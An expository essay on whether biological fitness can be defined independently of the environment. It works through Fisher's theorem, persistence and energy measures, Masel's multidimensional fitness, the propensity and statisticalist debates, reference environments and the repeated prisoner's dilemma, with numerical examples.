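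Birch (2015) disagrees in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Selection changes how common each gene is, which can change the average effects of genes, as when hawks spread. Selection is therefore itself one cause of the part that Fisher left out. Birch argues that adding "in a constant environment" does not help, because in such cases selection cannot act without changing the environment in Fisher's broad sense. The revised claim then applies only where genes do not interact and fitness does not depend on frequency, and biologists already knew that selection raises average fitness under those conditions.

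Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how much of the change to attribute to selection. On either view, the theorem does not provide an environment-independent measure, because the variance must be calculated from current fitness values. Price saw this as the theorem's most serious defect. He wanted a theorem about fitness "defined in terms of some fixed standard", and ended his paper by challenging others to find one.

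### Organisms that act as if maximising fitness

Many biologists who study behaviour focus less on a population's average than on individuals, and treat each individual as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness. Grafen's Formal Darwinism project is an attempt to justify this practice mathematically. It connects changes in gene frequency with the kind of optimisation problem economists use, which has a set of possible strategies and a quantity to maximise. In the basic version, that quantity is an individual's expected offspring relative to the population average.

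The project's main results are four links between selection and optimal behavior. If every individual behaves optimally, selection has no differences to act on and no available alternative would spread. Conversely, if both of those conditions hold, every individual behaves optimally. If all individuals fall equally short of the optimum, selection again has no differences to act on, but a better strategy would spread if it appeared. If individuals differ in how well they do, genes associated with doing better become more common.

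These links depend on strong assumptions. The original proofs assume no mutations, fitness that does not depend on frequency, and the same environmental challenges for all individuals. A later version allows social interactions by replacing an individual's own offspring with inclusive fitness, which also includes its effects on the reproduction of relatives. Other researchers suggest handling frequency dependence by counting the current mix of strategies as part of the environment. Birch notes that the best strategy may then differ a generation later.

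Birch's main objection is that a population in which everyone is optimal is not the same as one that has stopped evolving. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause severe anaemia. Where malaria is common, a population can settle at a stable mix of people with no copies, one copy and two copies, so not everyone has the best combination. Conversely, if everyone had one copy, everyone would be optimal, but about a quarter of the next generation would have none and a quarter would have two.

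The links also hold when types replace one another in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, so they are no reason to expect a population to approach an optimum. Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Formal Darwinism establishes a general maximisation principle. He suggests starting instead with traits that seem close to optimal and asking which special conditions in the organism's past made this possible.

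Even if the project met these objections, its optimum would still depend on the environment. The assumption that all individuals face the same challenges fixes one set of conditions, and a different strategy could be optimal under others.

### Having descendants in the distant future

Measuring fitness by the number of offspring in the next generation can favour a type that is heading for extinction. In 1953, the geneticist John Thoday proposed measuring it instead as the probability of having descendants after a very long period, such as 100 million years. In 1984, William Cooper proposed a related measure, the expected time until a type dies out.

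The annual plants with dormant seeds show the appeal of this approach. If wet and dry years are equally likely, a founder whose seeds all germinate has an expected $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ descendants after ten years, but the probability that it has any is only 1 in 1,024. A founder of the type that germinates a third of its seeds each year has only about 18 expected descendants, but its line is far more likely to survive. A measure of persistence correctly favours the second type.

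The environment is still part of the calculation. If $E$ now stands for a whole possible future, with its climate, diseases and competitors, then

$$P(X\text{ persists}) = \sum_E P(E)\,P(X\text{ persists in }E).$$

Suppose a specialist has a 90% chance of persisting if the climate becomes wetter and a 20% chance if it becomes drier, while a generalist has a 50% chance either way. The specialist has the better overall chance only if the probability of a wetter future is above 3/7, or about 43%. The persistence measure therefore averages over environments instead of removing them, and a change in their probabilities can reverse the ranking. (The same is true of a long-run formula by the philosophers Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey, which uses the number of descendants in each possible future.)

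This average could still be mind-independent. If a wetter future has a real probability of 60%, the specialist's chance of persisting is 62%, whatever anyone believes. But that chance depends on the planet as well as the specialist, and it would be different on a planet that was likely to become drier.

The ranking can also depend on the length of time considered. Suppose one type has a 10% risk of extinction every century, and another has a 40% risk in the first century but 2% in each later century. The first is more likely to survive for one century (90% against 60%), but the second is more likely to survive for ten (50% against 35%). Over an infinite period, every type would probably score zero, so the measure could not rank them.

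Cooper's measure doesn't require choosing a time period, but a small chance of lasting a very long time can dominate the expected value. A type with a 1% chance of lasting 10 million years and a 99% chance of dying out almost at once has an expected lifetime of about 100,000 years, so it would score higher than a type certain to last 50,000 years.

Long-term persistence partly measures a lineage's ability to change, since after 100 million years a type's descendants may have none of the traits that biologists set out to compare. Birds descend from dinosaurs, but their survival is poor evidence that their dinosaur ancestors had a better body plan than another reptile. Persistence may also poorly predict what natural selection will do now, because a type that is likely to die out eventually can first displace one with better long-term prospects.

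### Energy as a common currency

Counting offspring is of little use for comparing species. An oak can produce thousands of acorns a year and an elephant has one calf every few years, but that does not make the oak fitter. Energy, however, can be measured in the same unit for both. In the 1970s, the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed understanding fitness as control of energy, with natural selection favouring organisms that can obtain more of it for growth and reproduction.

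In 1993, James Brown, Pablo Marquet and Mark Taper defined fitness more exactly, as the rate at which an organism turns energy from its environment into offspring. In their model, an animal has to gather energy and then convert it. Larger mammals can gather more, but smaller ones convert it faster for their size, so the rate is highest at an intermediate weight of roughly 100 grams. They used this to explain why so many mammal species are about that size.

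The result would not justify calling a 100-gram mammal fitter than an elephant in every environment. The energy an animal can gather depends on the available food and its competitors. For example, a small seed-eater would starve where the only food was coarse grass. A high rate of reproduction also helps little if predators kill nearly all the young.

Brown, Hall and Sibly (2018), in *Equal fitness paradigm explained by a trade-off between generation time and energy production rate*, measured energy over a whole generation instead. The energy that each gram of parent passes on to surviving offspring is the product of four quantities:

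$$\text{energy passed on} = P \times G \times F \times Q.$$

Here $P$ is the rate at which a gram of organism produces new biomass, $G$ is the generation time, $F$ is the fraction of the new biomass that ends up in surviving offspring, and $Q$ is the energy in a gram of biomass. Large, cold organisms produce biomass more slowly per gram than small, warm ones, but they generally have longer generations.

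For example, suppose a gram of a small animal produces 0.1 grams of biomass a day over a 100-day generation, and a gram of a large one produces 0.01 grams a day over 1,000 days. Both produce 10 grams per generation. If a tenth of this ends up in surviving offspring, each gram of parent leaves one gram of offspring in both species. According to Brown and colleagues, dry biomass contains about 22.4 kilojoules per gram in all kinds of organism, so both species also pass on the same amount of energy.

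A press release from SUNY ESF, Charles Hall's university, illustrates the trade-off with an elephant and a single-celled alga, and reports his conclusion that all organisms are, on average, equally fit for survival. But much of this equality follows from the assumption that populations are stable. In any species whose numbers and body size stay the same, each gram of parent must leave one gram of surviving offspring on average. The figure of 22.4 kilojoules is then just the energy content of that gram. *Universal Rules of Life*, a later review, acknowledges that the idea "may seem tautological".

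The empirical part is the evidence for how organisms of such different sizes achieve this balance, including the trade-off between production rate and generation time and the similar energy content of their tissues. The fraction of biomass that ends up in surviving offspring varies more, from about 10% to 50%. In stable populations, the other quantities must compensate for this fivefold difference, which would be enormous if it were a difference in fitness.

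A measure also cannot rank species if it gives them all equal scores. In 1500, a dodo and a rat living in separate stable populations would have scored about the same, and their scores could not have been used to predict which would do better once people brought rats to Mauritius. Metz and colleagues reached a similar result without using energy, since every established type has a long-run growth rate of zero in the environment it creates. The energy score can differ between species when populations grow or shrink, but it then depends on the environment again.

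In a University of Reading press release, the researchers say that "there is no single way of living and using energy that is best", and that competitors soon counter any temporary advantage. Van Valen called this the Red Queen phenomenon, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

### Fitness as several numbers

Masel (2014), in *Eco-evolutionary "fitness" in 3 dimensions*, takes a different approach, describing each genetic type by several properties of its own and then calculating how it will do at different levels of crowding. The three main properties are:

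- $r$, how fast the type multiplies when there is plenty of room
- $K$, the highest population density it can sustain, which is greater if each individual needs less territory
- $c$, its ability to win contests for territory or mates

The three quantities have different units. The first is a rate per unit of time, the second is a number of individuals (or an amount of biomass) per unit of area, and the third has no units because only its size relative to the population average matters. Masel wants to include two kinds of competition that biologists usually model separately. An animal that breeds faster can increase the population, whereas one that is better at winning mates may only take them from its rivals.

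In her main equation, the growth rate of type $i$ is

$$b_i\left(1 - D + \frac{c_i}{\bar{c}}D\right)(1 - D) - \mu_i,$$

where $D$ is the fraction of the territory that the population needs, $\bar{c}$ is the average competitive ability, $b_i$ is the type's birth rate in an empty habitat and $\mu_i$ is a death rate that does not depend on crowding. When $D$ is zero, this reduces to $b_i - \mu_i$, which is $r$. As $D$ rises, competitive ability matters more.

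Suppose a fast type has $b = 1$ and $c = 1$, a competitive type has $b = 0.8$ and $c = 2$, and both have a death rate of 0.1. If they are equally common, the average competitive ability is 1.5.

| Fraction of territory needed ($D$) | Growth rate of fast type | Growth rate of competitive type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1/3 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The fast type is fitter in an uncrowded habitat and the competitive type in a crowded one, even though their properties have not changed. The level of crowding at which the ranking reverses also depends on which type is more common. The ranking reverses when about 25% of the territory is occupied if nearly all individuals are fast, and when about 40% is occupied if nearly all are competitive.

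If types differ only in how much territory they need, needing less gives a type no advantage over its neighbours in this model, because the unused space is equally available to everyone. Masel therefore expects selection to favour needing less territory only when groups compete with one another, even though it can be better for the whole population.

Types can sometimes be put in a single ranking even when they are compared on several properties. If one type is at least as good as another in birth rate, competitive ability and death rate, and better in one of them, it grows faster in the model at every density short of completely full territory. If each type is better at something, the ranking depends on the weight given to each property. Adding the properties together would not work, because changing the unit of time from days to hours would change the total and could change the order. Multiplying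 $r$ by $c$ avoids this problem, but Masel derives that product as the measure of relative fitness only for crowded populations with a low death rate.

Masel cites several studies, mostly of microbes, in which types that multiplied faster also reached higher densities. This pattern suggests that some types are generally better and others generally worse. She argues that it could explain why a mutation that helps in one environment so often helps in others. But in some experiments with yeast and bacteria, types that multiplied faster reached lower densities, and in fruit flies and the single-celled *Paramecium*, better competitors tended to multiply more slowly. Killifish from crowded natural populations also competed better but grew more slowly than those from sparse ones, although both could sustain the same density.

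A single number for competitive ability also cannot represent cycles in which each type beats the next, such as the one among toxin-producing, resistant and sensitive bacteria. Masel's properties are intrinsic only within a given set of physical conditions. The ranking of the yeast mutants changed in salty medium, for example, so a biologist would have to measure their properties again in each medium.

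## Whether fitness is a fact about organisms or about our descriptions

Fitness still depends on the environment when it is divided into several numbers, but as the example of iron and cobalt showed, this dependence alone does not make it any less mind-independent. A separate question is whether organisms have any property that a fitness value describes. Some philosophers hold that fitness is a real tendency of living things, and others that it only summarises how many were born and how many died.

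### A tendency to leave offspring

The propensity interpretation, which Robert Brandon proposed in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, treats fitness as a fact about organisms. It defines an organism's fitness as its tendency to leave offspring, described by its probabilities of leaving none, one, two, and so on.

The interpretation also lets biologists separate selection from drift, which is change in a population due to chance. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness: Philosophical Problems*, compare drift to tossing a fair coin. The share of heads is often far from half in three tosses but rarely in 300. Similarly, the shares of two equally fit types fluctuate more in a small population than in a large one. If fitness were just the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, the luckier type would be fitter by definition.

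A tendency is harder to measure than a count. Suppose biologists estimate that two types' fitnesses are in the ratio 7:3, but both types leave the same number of offspring in the next generation. Either chance intervened or the estimate was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that earlier counts cannot show which, because chance may have affected them too, and that biologists need independent knowledge of how well each type's traits suit its conditions. Replication also helps, since chance is unlikely to push dozens of separate populations in the same direction. Still, a tendency may exist even if no one can measure it.

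Turning the tendency into a ranking is a bigger problem. An early definition called one organism fitter than another if it would probably leave more offspring. Suppose three types leave the following numbers, each with probability one-third:

- Type 1 leaves 2, 4 or 9
- Type 2 leaves 1, 6 or 8
- Type 3 leaves 3, 5 or 7

Type 1 has a 5/9 chance of leaving more offspring than type 2, type 2 has the same chance against type 3, and type 3 has the same chance against type 1. If the fitter type is defined as the one more likely to leave more offspring, the ranking is therefore circular, even though the types do not affect each other and each has an expected 5 offspring.

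Brandon avoided circles by giving each organism a single number, its expected offspring. But expected offspring can mislead. Some fruit flies carry a "grandchildless" mutation, which leaves their number of offspring unchanged but makes all those offspring sterile. Variation matters too, as the geometric mean showed, so in 1990 Brandon subtracted a correction:

$$A^*(O,E) = \sum_i P(Q_i)\,Q_i - f(E,\sigma^2),$$

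where $Q_i$ is a possible number of offspring for organism $O$ in environment $E$, $P(Q_i)$ is its probability, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the number of offspring. He did not specify the function $f$, because it differs from case to case. For type A, with equally common wet and dry years, the correction is about 0.25. If the plants instead vary independently of one another within each year, in a field that always holds 100 plants, a result by the geneticist John Gillespie implies a correction of only about 0.005.

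Critics reply that this is a list of measures, not a definition. In *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (2013), Pence and Ramsey call it an infinite disjunction of equations. According to the encyclopedia, the list can never be complete, because every successful way of reproducing makes a counter-strategy possible for competitors.

A quantity can be real even if calculating it requires many formulas. Physicists use different formulas for the drag on slow and fast objects, and drag is a real force. But physicists can identify what all those formulas calculate, whereas Brandon's schema does not specify what the corrected numbers have in common. The objection therefore challenges the idea that fitness is one property, but does not settle whether each item on the list describes something mind-independent.

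### Counting every possible descendant

Pence and Ramsey try to replace the list with a single formula. They consider every population of descendants that an organism might leave, over an unlimited future. Written in two steps, the formula is

$$F = \lim_{t\to\infty} e^{L(t)/t}, \qquad L(t) = \int_{\Omega} \ln\phi(\omega,t)\,\Pr(\omega)\,d\omega.$$

Each part has a simple job:

- $\omega$ is one possible history of the organism's descendants, and $\Omega$ is the set of all such histories.
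- $\Pr(\omega)$ is the probability of that history.
- $\phi(\omega,t)$ is the number of descendants alive at time $t$ in that history. Taking its logarithm turns repeated multiplication into addition.
- The integral, $L(t)$, averages these logarithms over all the histories.
- Dividing by $t$ gives the average growth per unit of time, and the limit extends this to the indefinite future.
- The exponential function turns the result back into a multiplier.

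Type B always doubles, so $\phi$ is $2^t$. Its logarithm is $t\ln 2$. Dividing by $t$ gives $\ln 2$, and taking the exponential gives $F = 2$. For type A with equally common wet and dry years, the average logarithm is $\tfrac{1}{2}t\ln 3$, so $F = \sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. These are the geometric means from the earlier comparison.

The formula also handles the sterile flies, since a line that ends with sterile offspring has no later descendants. Because it measures time in years rather than generations, a type that has the same number of young at an earlier age scores higher. Pence and Ramsey show that $F$ reduces to expected offspring when there are no effects on later generations and variation is negligible.

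However, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so even a 1% chance of leaving no descendants makes an organism's average logarithm minus infinity and its $F$ zero. Any seedling can be eaten, so taken literally, the definition gives every plant a fitness of zero. Pence and Ramsey assume that a lineage always has some chance of surviving, which they admit is biologically unrealistic, but the average can be finite only if survival is certain.

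Pence and Ramsey also mention treating a population as extinct when it falls below some small number. If that means counting an extinct line as a small fixed number instead of zero, the formula no longer distinguishes the organisms in one of their own examples. One organism and its descendants always leave one offspring each, while the other and its descendants leave none or two with equal probability. They rightly consider the first fitter, since the second line will almost certainly die out. But a fixed number divided by an ever longer time approaches zero, so both organisms would get $F = 1$.

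### The formula in a crowded field

The formula's assumptions also rule out crowding. Pence and Ramsey call it the "density-independent, non-chaotic limit" of more general models, and say that it cannot be a complete answer for this reason. (The Stanford Encyclopedia states this assumption the wrong way round, as density dependence.)

A crowded field shows how much the restriction matters. If the field can hold only 1,000 plants, a founder can have at most 1,000 living descendants, and the natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9. Dividing by 100 years gives 0.069, or a yearly multiplier of about 1.07. After 10,000 years the multiplier is about 1.0007, and in the limit it is exactly 1. A type that settles at only 100 plants also scores 1, as do hawks and doves at their stable mix and a mutant that replaces everyone else.

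A losing type gets 0 or 1, depending on how the formula treats extinction. At best, $F$ separates types that last from types that don't, but it does not measure how strongly selection favours one over the other. Since no population can grow forever, this affects every real species over a long enough period.

The more general models handle crowding by using invasion fitness, the growth rate of a rare newcomer among residents. In the earlier example, A would multiply by 0.87 a year among B plants, and B by 1.15 a year among A plants. B will therefore win, but each rate describes a plant among particular neighbours. The failure of $F$ in a crowded field is thus evidence that fitness depends on the environment, but it gives no reason to think that fitness depends on what biologists believe.

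### Descendants unlike their ancestors

Even in an uncrowded world, $F$ covers far more than how well an organism suits its surroundings. Bourrat, Deaven and Villegas (2024), in *Evolvability*, give the example of an ancient aquatic creature. All of its possible descendants count towards its $F$, including some that have wings and live on land, but nobody would call the creature well adapted to flying.

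Bourrat and colleagues therefore sort an organism's possible descendants by whether they keep its type and whether they live in its environment. This gives four components:

| | Same environment | Different environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Same type** | Adaptedness: a dark moth in permanently sooty woods | Robustness: a reptile whose unchanged descendants survive new climates |
| **Changed type** | Evolvability at home: a snake whose descendants become resistant to a local disease | Evolvability elsewhere: a bear whose descendants evolve shorter fur as the climate warms |

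Two organisms can be equally well adapted now but have different prospects. One of the snakes reproduces sexually and the other doesn't, and mutations that help against the disease are equally common in both lines. In the sexual line, two snakes with different helpful mutations can have young that carry both, while the asexual line has to acquire them one after the other. Similarly, two bears may have equally warm fur, but in one of them any mutation that shortens the fur also causes serious harm.

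This division helps explain why a trait can be a disadvantage now and still increase long-term success, as sexual reproduction may do. But it works better as a way of thinking than as a calculation. The formula takes the logarithm of a lineage's total size, which is not the sum of the logarithms of its parts, so the contributions of changed and unchanged descendants in the same lineage cannot simply be added.

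The division also requires a reference environment, the set of conditions that count as the organism's own. Bourrat and colleagues accept that researchers can choose this environment differently. The bear's tolerance of heat is part of its adaptedness if the reference environment includes hot summers, but counts as robustness if that environment includes only cold weather. The choice changes the value of each component but not the bear's prospects.

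### Whether an animal's luck changes its fitness

The choice of conditions matters for short-term fitness too. Suppose young animals of a certain species are more likely to survive if they find a rare food rich in carotenoids. Does an animal's fitness go up when it finds this food?

When an animal finds food, its fitness changes on a dynamic view but not on a static one, which treats fitness as a summary of everything that might happen to the animal, including finding the food. Ramsey called the static version "block fitness" in 2006. Takacs and Bourrat (2021), in *Fitness: static or dynamic?*, point out that biologists usually use the dynamic version. In the Gouldian finch, for example, aggressive red-headed birds spread when they are rare but become less successful when they are common, because they are then worse parents. A biologist tracking the finches would naturally say that the red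 birds' fitness had fallen.

The philosopher Marshall Abrams proposed a way to keep both views. In his carotenoid example there are two types, and the first gains more from finding the food but suffers more from missing it. If $S$ stands for surviving to maturity and $E$ for finding the food, then

$$P(S_1\mid E) > P(S_2\mid E), \qquad P(S_1\mid \text{not }E) < P(S_2\mid \text{not }E).$$

These four probabilities stay fixed throughout an animal's life, and finding the food changes which of them applies. The red finches can be treated the same way, with one fitness value for each share of red birds in the population. On this account, static and dynamic fitness are two ways of reporting the same facts, since static fitness is the full set of values and dynamic fitness is the value for the current condition. But someone still has to decide which conditions get their own values.

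### Rich ground and poor ground

In 2009, Abrams called this the problem of the reference environment. Takacs and Bourrat describe a hypothetical case in which the choice of conditions seems to determine whether natural selection is happening. It has two types, which we can imagine as plants. Half of each type grow on rich ground and half on poor, and both types are equally likely to land on either.

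| Average number of offspring | Rich ground | Poor ground | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich-soil type | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Poor-soil type | 6 | 10 | 8 |

A biologist who treats the two kinds of ground as separate environments finds strong selection in each, in opposite directions, while one who treats the whole field as a single environment finds two equally fit types and no selection. The two types also have equal variances (0.8 on each kind of ground and 4.8 over the whole field), so comparing variances does not show either to be fitter.

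The biologist could also keep dividing the environments. On rich ground, the rich-soil plants leave between 9 and 11 offspring each, perhaps because some get more shade than others. Shady and sunny rich ground would then be two environments, and each could be divided again. If this continues until every plant has its own environment, no two plants can be compared under the same conditions.

Abrams roughly limits how finely the environment can be divided by counting only conditions that members of the population are likely to meet repeatedly. Rich soil counts, but one seedling's encounter with a particular cow is too specific. Within this limit, researchers can divide the environment in whatever way suits their purpose. He holds that their choice draws attention to some causal relations and away from others, but that all of these relations exist regardless. To explain how a whole population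 evolves over several generations, however, researchers need what he calls an inclusive description, which covers all the recurring conditions and the chance of meeting each.

Takacs and Bourrat find this too permissive. The lower limit rules out absurdly fine divisions, but it allows both descriptions of the field. What counts as inclusive also depends on the period studied. If a population spends long stretches entirely on rich ground, a description of rich ground alone may be the best guide to the next 100 generations but a poor guide to the next 10,000. More inclusive descriptions also come closer to the single average of 8, which hides the opposing effects. Takacs and Bourrat insist that selection in an actual population either occurs or doesn't, and that the answer should not depend on a researcher's preferences.

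But the two descriptions are consistent. Half of 10 plus half of 6 is 8, so the overall figures follow from the local ones. Selection can favour one type on rich ground and the other on poor ground while favouring neither across the whole field.

Takacs and Bourrat argue that the descriptions lead to different predictions if the nutrient supply changes. If three-quarters of the ground became rich, the rich-soil type would average 9 offspring and the poor-soil type 7. A biologist who had recorded only the two overall averages of 8 would not have foreseen this, but would still have been right about the field as it was. The biologist would be wrong to assume that an average for half-rich ground holds for other mixtures.

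The outcome also depends on how far the seeds travel. Suppose each kind of ground starts with five plants of each type. The five rich-soil plants on rich ground leave 50 offspring and their five neighbours leave 30, so the rich-soil type's share there rises from 50% to 62.5%. If seeds stay close to their parents and there is enough room, that share reaches about 74% a generation later, and the field separates into two different populations. If seeds scatter over the whole field, each generation starts evenly mixed again. How far seeds travel is a fact about the seeds and the wind, so it gives a reason to prefer one description to the other that doesn't depend on anyone's research interests.

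The case does show that "Is natural selection occurring in this population?" can be an incomplete question. Takacs and Bourrat see this as a serious drawback because they want a yes-or-no answer. Someone who specifies the conditions can get a definite answer for each kind of ground and another for the whole field.

### Organisms that choose or build their environments

The calculation for the field assumes that the ground is already there and that seeds land on it at random. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in the 1980s that organisms are rarely so passive, because they partly determine which features of their surroundings affect them. For example, stones matter to a thrush that breaks snail shells on them, while a woodpecker in the same garden uses the bark of the trees. Organisms also alter their surroundings, as beavers do when they dam streams. Biologists now call this niche construction.

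Where a type's members settle can change its fitness even if its success in each place stays the same. Suppose the rich-soil type's seeds settle on rich ground 80% of the time, perhaps because they stick to damp soil. The type then averages $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2$ offspring, compared with 8 for an otherwise identical rival whose seeds land at random. A biologist who averaged over the whole field, which is half rich and half poor, would get 8 for both types and miss the advantage. The average has to use the conditions each type meets, and these depend partly on the type.

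Altering the environment has a further effect, because it changes conditions for others as well. Suppose instead that seeds land at random but the rich-soil type fertilises the ground, so that the share of rich ground rises from half to three-quarters. The rich-soil type's average rises from 8 to 9 and its rival's falls from 8 to 7. If the soil stays rich, later generations inherit the improved ground as well as their parents' genes. Lewontin wrote this two-way influence as a pair of linked equations,

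$$\frac{dO}{dt} = f(O,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = g(O,E),$$

in which the changes in the organisms and in the environment each depend on both.

"The fitness of this type in this environment" can therefore be ambiguous, because the environment may be the field before the plants have fertilised it or the field they create. The environment that a resident creates, which Metz and colleagues wrote as $E_{attr}(X)$, is a simple case of the second. A biologist can predict the next generation from the present state of the ground, but also needs to know how the ground will change to predict where evolution will end.

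Niche construction makes it hard to list the environments first and then rank the types in them, but it does not make fitness a matter of description. A beaver dam holds back water and affects the number of young beavers however biologists describe it.

### Whether fitness causes anything

The statisticalist view is more sceptical. According to the philosophers Mohan Matthen and André Ariew (2002), the fitness in biologists' equations measures evolutionary change but does not cause it. Similarly, a country's life expectancy may fall because of an epidemic, and insurers use it to predict deaths, but it does not cause any deaths. On the statisticalist view, predators, diseases and food shortages cause births and deaths, and fitness summarises the results.

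Matthen and Ariew argue that very different causes can produce the same fitness values. In one population, a type may do better because of the sex ratio of its young, and in another because of how it cares for them. If both types have a 5% advantage, the same equations describe both. The statisticalists conclude that the 5% is not a further cause shared by the two populations.

In 2010, Denis Walsh argued that fitness cannot be a cause because it violates the principle that if a drug helps men and also helps women, it must help people overall, as long as it does not change anyone's sex. He used Gillespie's result that variation between individuals in offspring number is a greater handicap in a small population than in a large one. When the average number of offspring is close to 1, the handicap is roughly the variance divided by the population size.

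Suppose plants of a steady type always leave one offspring, while plants of a variable type average 1.05 with a variance of 2. In a group of 20, the variable type's corrected fitness is about $1.05 - 2/20 = 0.95$, so the steady type is fitter. In a group of 100, it is about $1.05 - 2/100 = 1.03$, so the variable type is fitter. If we describe 100 plants as five groups of 20, the steady type seems fitter in every group but less fit overall.

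Otsuka, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Why the causal view of fitness survives*, reply that Walsh misuses the model. The population size in Gillespie's formula is the number of individuals in a real population, and researchers cannot change it by drawing lines on a map. The steady type has the advantage if walls divide the field into five populations that each stay at 20 plants, but the variable type has it if all 100 plants compete for the same places. The advantage reverses because Walsh's comparison combines these two different physical situations. Otsuka and colleagues also accuse Walsh of confusing ordinary probabilities with causal ones, which concern what would happen if someone intervened.

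This is a good answer to Walsh's argument, but it does not prove that fitness is a cause. Experiments show that traits are causes. For example, when Buskirk and colleagues removed a virus from an ancestral yeast, the late yeast began to win at every starting ratio. Both sides can accept this result, but they disagree about whether "fitness" refers to a cause in addition to the virus, the toxin and the immunity, or is only a convenient way of adding up their effects.

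Pence and Ramsey argue that biologists need the concept of fitness to explain selection. Millstein has proposed defining selection without the word "fitness", as a process in which physical differences between organisms causally affect reproduction. Pence and Ramsey object that every mammal has a unique pattern of hair follicles, and hair can affect survival, but a slightly different pattern does not amount to a selective difference. To decide which physical differences matter, and how much, a biologist has to measure their effect on reproduction, and they say that such a measure is a model of fitness. A statisticalist can accept this argument, because it shows that biologists need a measure but leaves open whether what they measure is a cause.

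In *Can fitness differences be a cause of evolution?*, Ramsey (2013) argues that the two camps are largely talking past each other because there are several concepts of fitness. In *A critical review of the statisticalist debate*, Otsuka (2016) is more hopeful that the debate can be settled. He separates disputes about the assumptions, applications and explanations of evolutionary theory, and aims to resolve each one.

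At least some of the disagreement seems to arise because biologists use "fitness" for the numbers of offspring they count, for the probabilities in their models, and for the physical capacities of organisms that make some outcomes more likely. Statisticalists are right that a probability in a model does not cause anything, and defenders of the propensity interpretation are right that a plant's roots and leaves affect how many seeds it produces.

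Even if the statisticalists are entirely right that fitness is a statistical summary and not a cause, it could still be mind-independent. A district's average rainfall does not cause rain, but a farmer who gets it wrong has made a factual mistake. A biologist who gets the average number of offspring wrong would also be making a factual mistake.

### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities in the definition of fitness pose a greater threat to mind-independence. Suppose someone knew the exact position of every seed, cow and gust of wind, and could calculate how many offspring each plant would leave. That person would give each plant's number a probability of 1. The propensity to leave offspring would then be the same as the number actually left, and the old charge of circularity would return. If other people assign different probabilities only because they know less, fitness partly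 describes their ignorance.

Some philosophers hold that the probabilities involved in fitness are part of nature. Brandon and Scott Carson suggested in 1996 that they might arise from quantum physics, in which some events seem to be irreducibly random. Quantum effects may well contribute to mutations, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no independent evidence that they explain most differences in fitness. Alex Rosenberg and David Kaplan suggested instead that the probabilities are those found in the physics of heat, where the exact motions of molecules matter less than their typical behaviour, but the source of those probabilities is also disputed.

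Biologists can work out fitness without knowing whether physical events are truly random. In the field of rich and poor ground, half the ground is rich and the wind scatters both types evenly. These facts fix the average at 8 offspring, even if the laws of physics determine the path of every seed. Similarly, a casino's long-run profits depend on the layout of its roulette wheels, whether or not each spin is truly random.

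But such an average describes a group of plants in a range of conditions, and a researcher has to choose both. The expected number of offspring is 8 for a rich-soil plant somewhere in the field, 10 for one known to be on rich ground, and perhaps 11 for one in a specific spot with a known amount of shade. The researcher chooses which of these averages to calculate but does not choose its value.

Under the propensity interpretation, therefore, an organism does not have exactly one fitness unless a single way of dividing up the conditions is correct, and nobody has shown that one is. There are instead many facts about fitness, each about a type in a stated range of conditions. If a botanist asks how fit a rich-soil plant is without naming any conditions, there is no single number to give.

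## Contests in which the best strategy depends on the opponents

Much of the difficulty with the field of rich and poor ground was deciding what counts as the environment. In a two-player game, the rules fix the moves and the payoffs, so the main thing left to specify is the opponent. That makes a simple game a good place to look for a strategy that is best in every environment.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

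In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, the best strategy does not depend on the opponent, because defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (5 points instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). But if both players defect, each gets 2 points less than if both had cooperated.

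Repetition changes this because a move can affect what the opponent does later. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability $\delta$, and consider two possible opponents. The first always defects. The second, called grim trigger, cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

Against the permanent defector, cooperating in the first round earns 0 instead of 1 and changes nothing afterwards, so a best reply has to start by defecting. Against grim trigger, a player who starts by defecting gets 5 and then at most 1 in every later round, while a player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round. The expected totals are

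$$5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{3}{1-\delta}.$$

Against grim trigger, cooperating throughout scores more than defecting first when $3 > 5(1-\delta) + \delta$, which means $\delta > 1/2$. A best reply then has to start by cooperating. No strategy can be a best reply to both grim trigger and the permanent defector, because its first move is wrong against one of them. Choosing the first move at random doesn't help, since it is sometimes wrong against each. With $\delta = 0.9$, cooperating first loses 1 point out of 10 against the permanent defector, while defecting first against grim trigger scores at most 14 points instead of 30.

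If the probability $\delta$ of another round is below 1/5, always defecting is the best strategy against every possible opponent. A player who cooperates loses at least 1 point in the current round. Cooperating can gain the player at most 4 points in each later round, because a player can score at most 5 in a round and can always secure at least 1 by defecting. The expected gain is therefore at most $4\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is less than 1 when $\delta$ is below 1/5.

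When $\delta$ is between 1/5 and 1/2, grim trigger is no longer a counterexample, but another opponent is. It defects in the first round, then cooperates forever if the player cooperated in that round and defects forever if not. Starting with cooperation can earn $5\delta/(1-\delta)$ against it, while starting with defection earns only $1/(1-\delta)$. With these payoffs, then, the game has one best strategy when $\delta$ is below 1/5 and none when it is above.

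### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the game to submit programs for a tournament. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match. Two players who always cooperated would each have scored 600, and two who always defected would each have scored 200.

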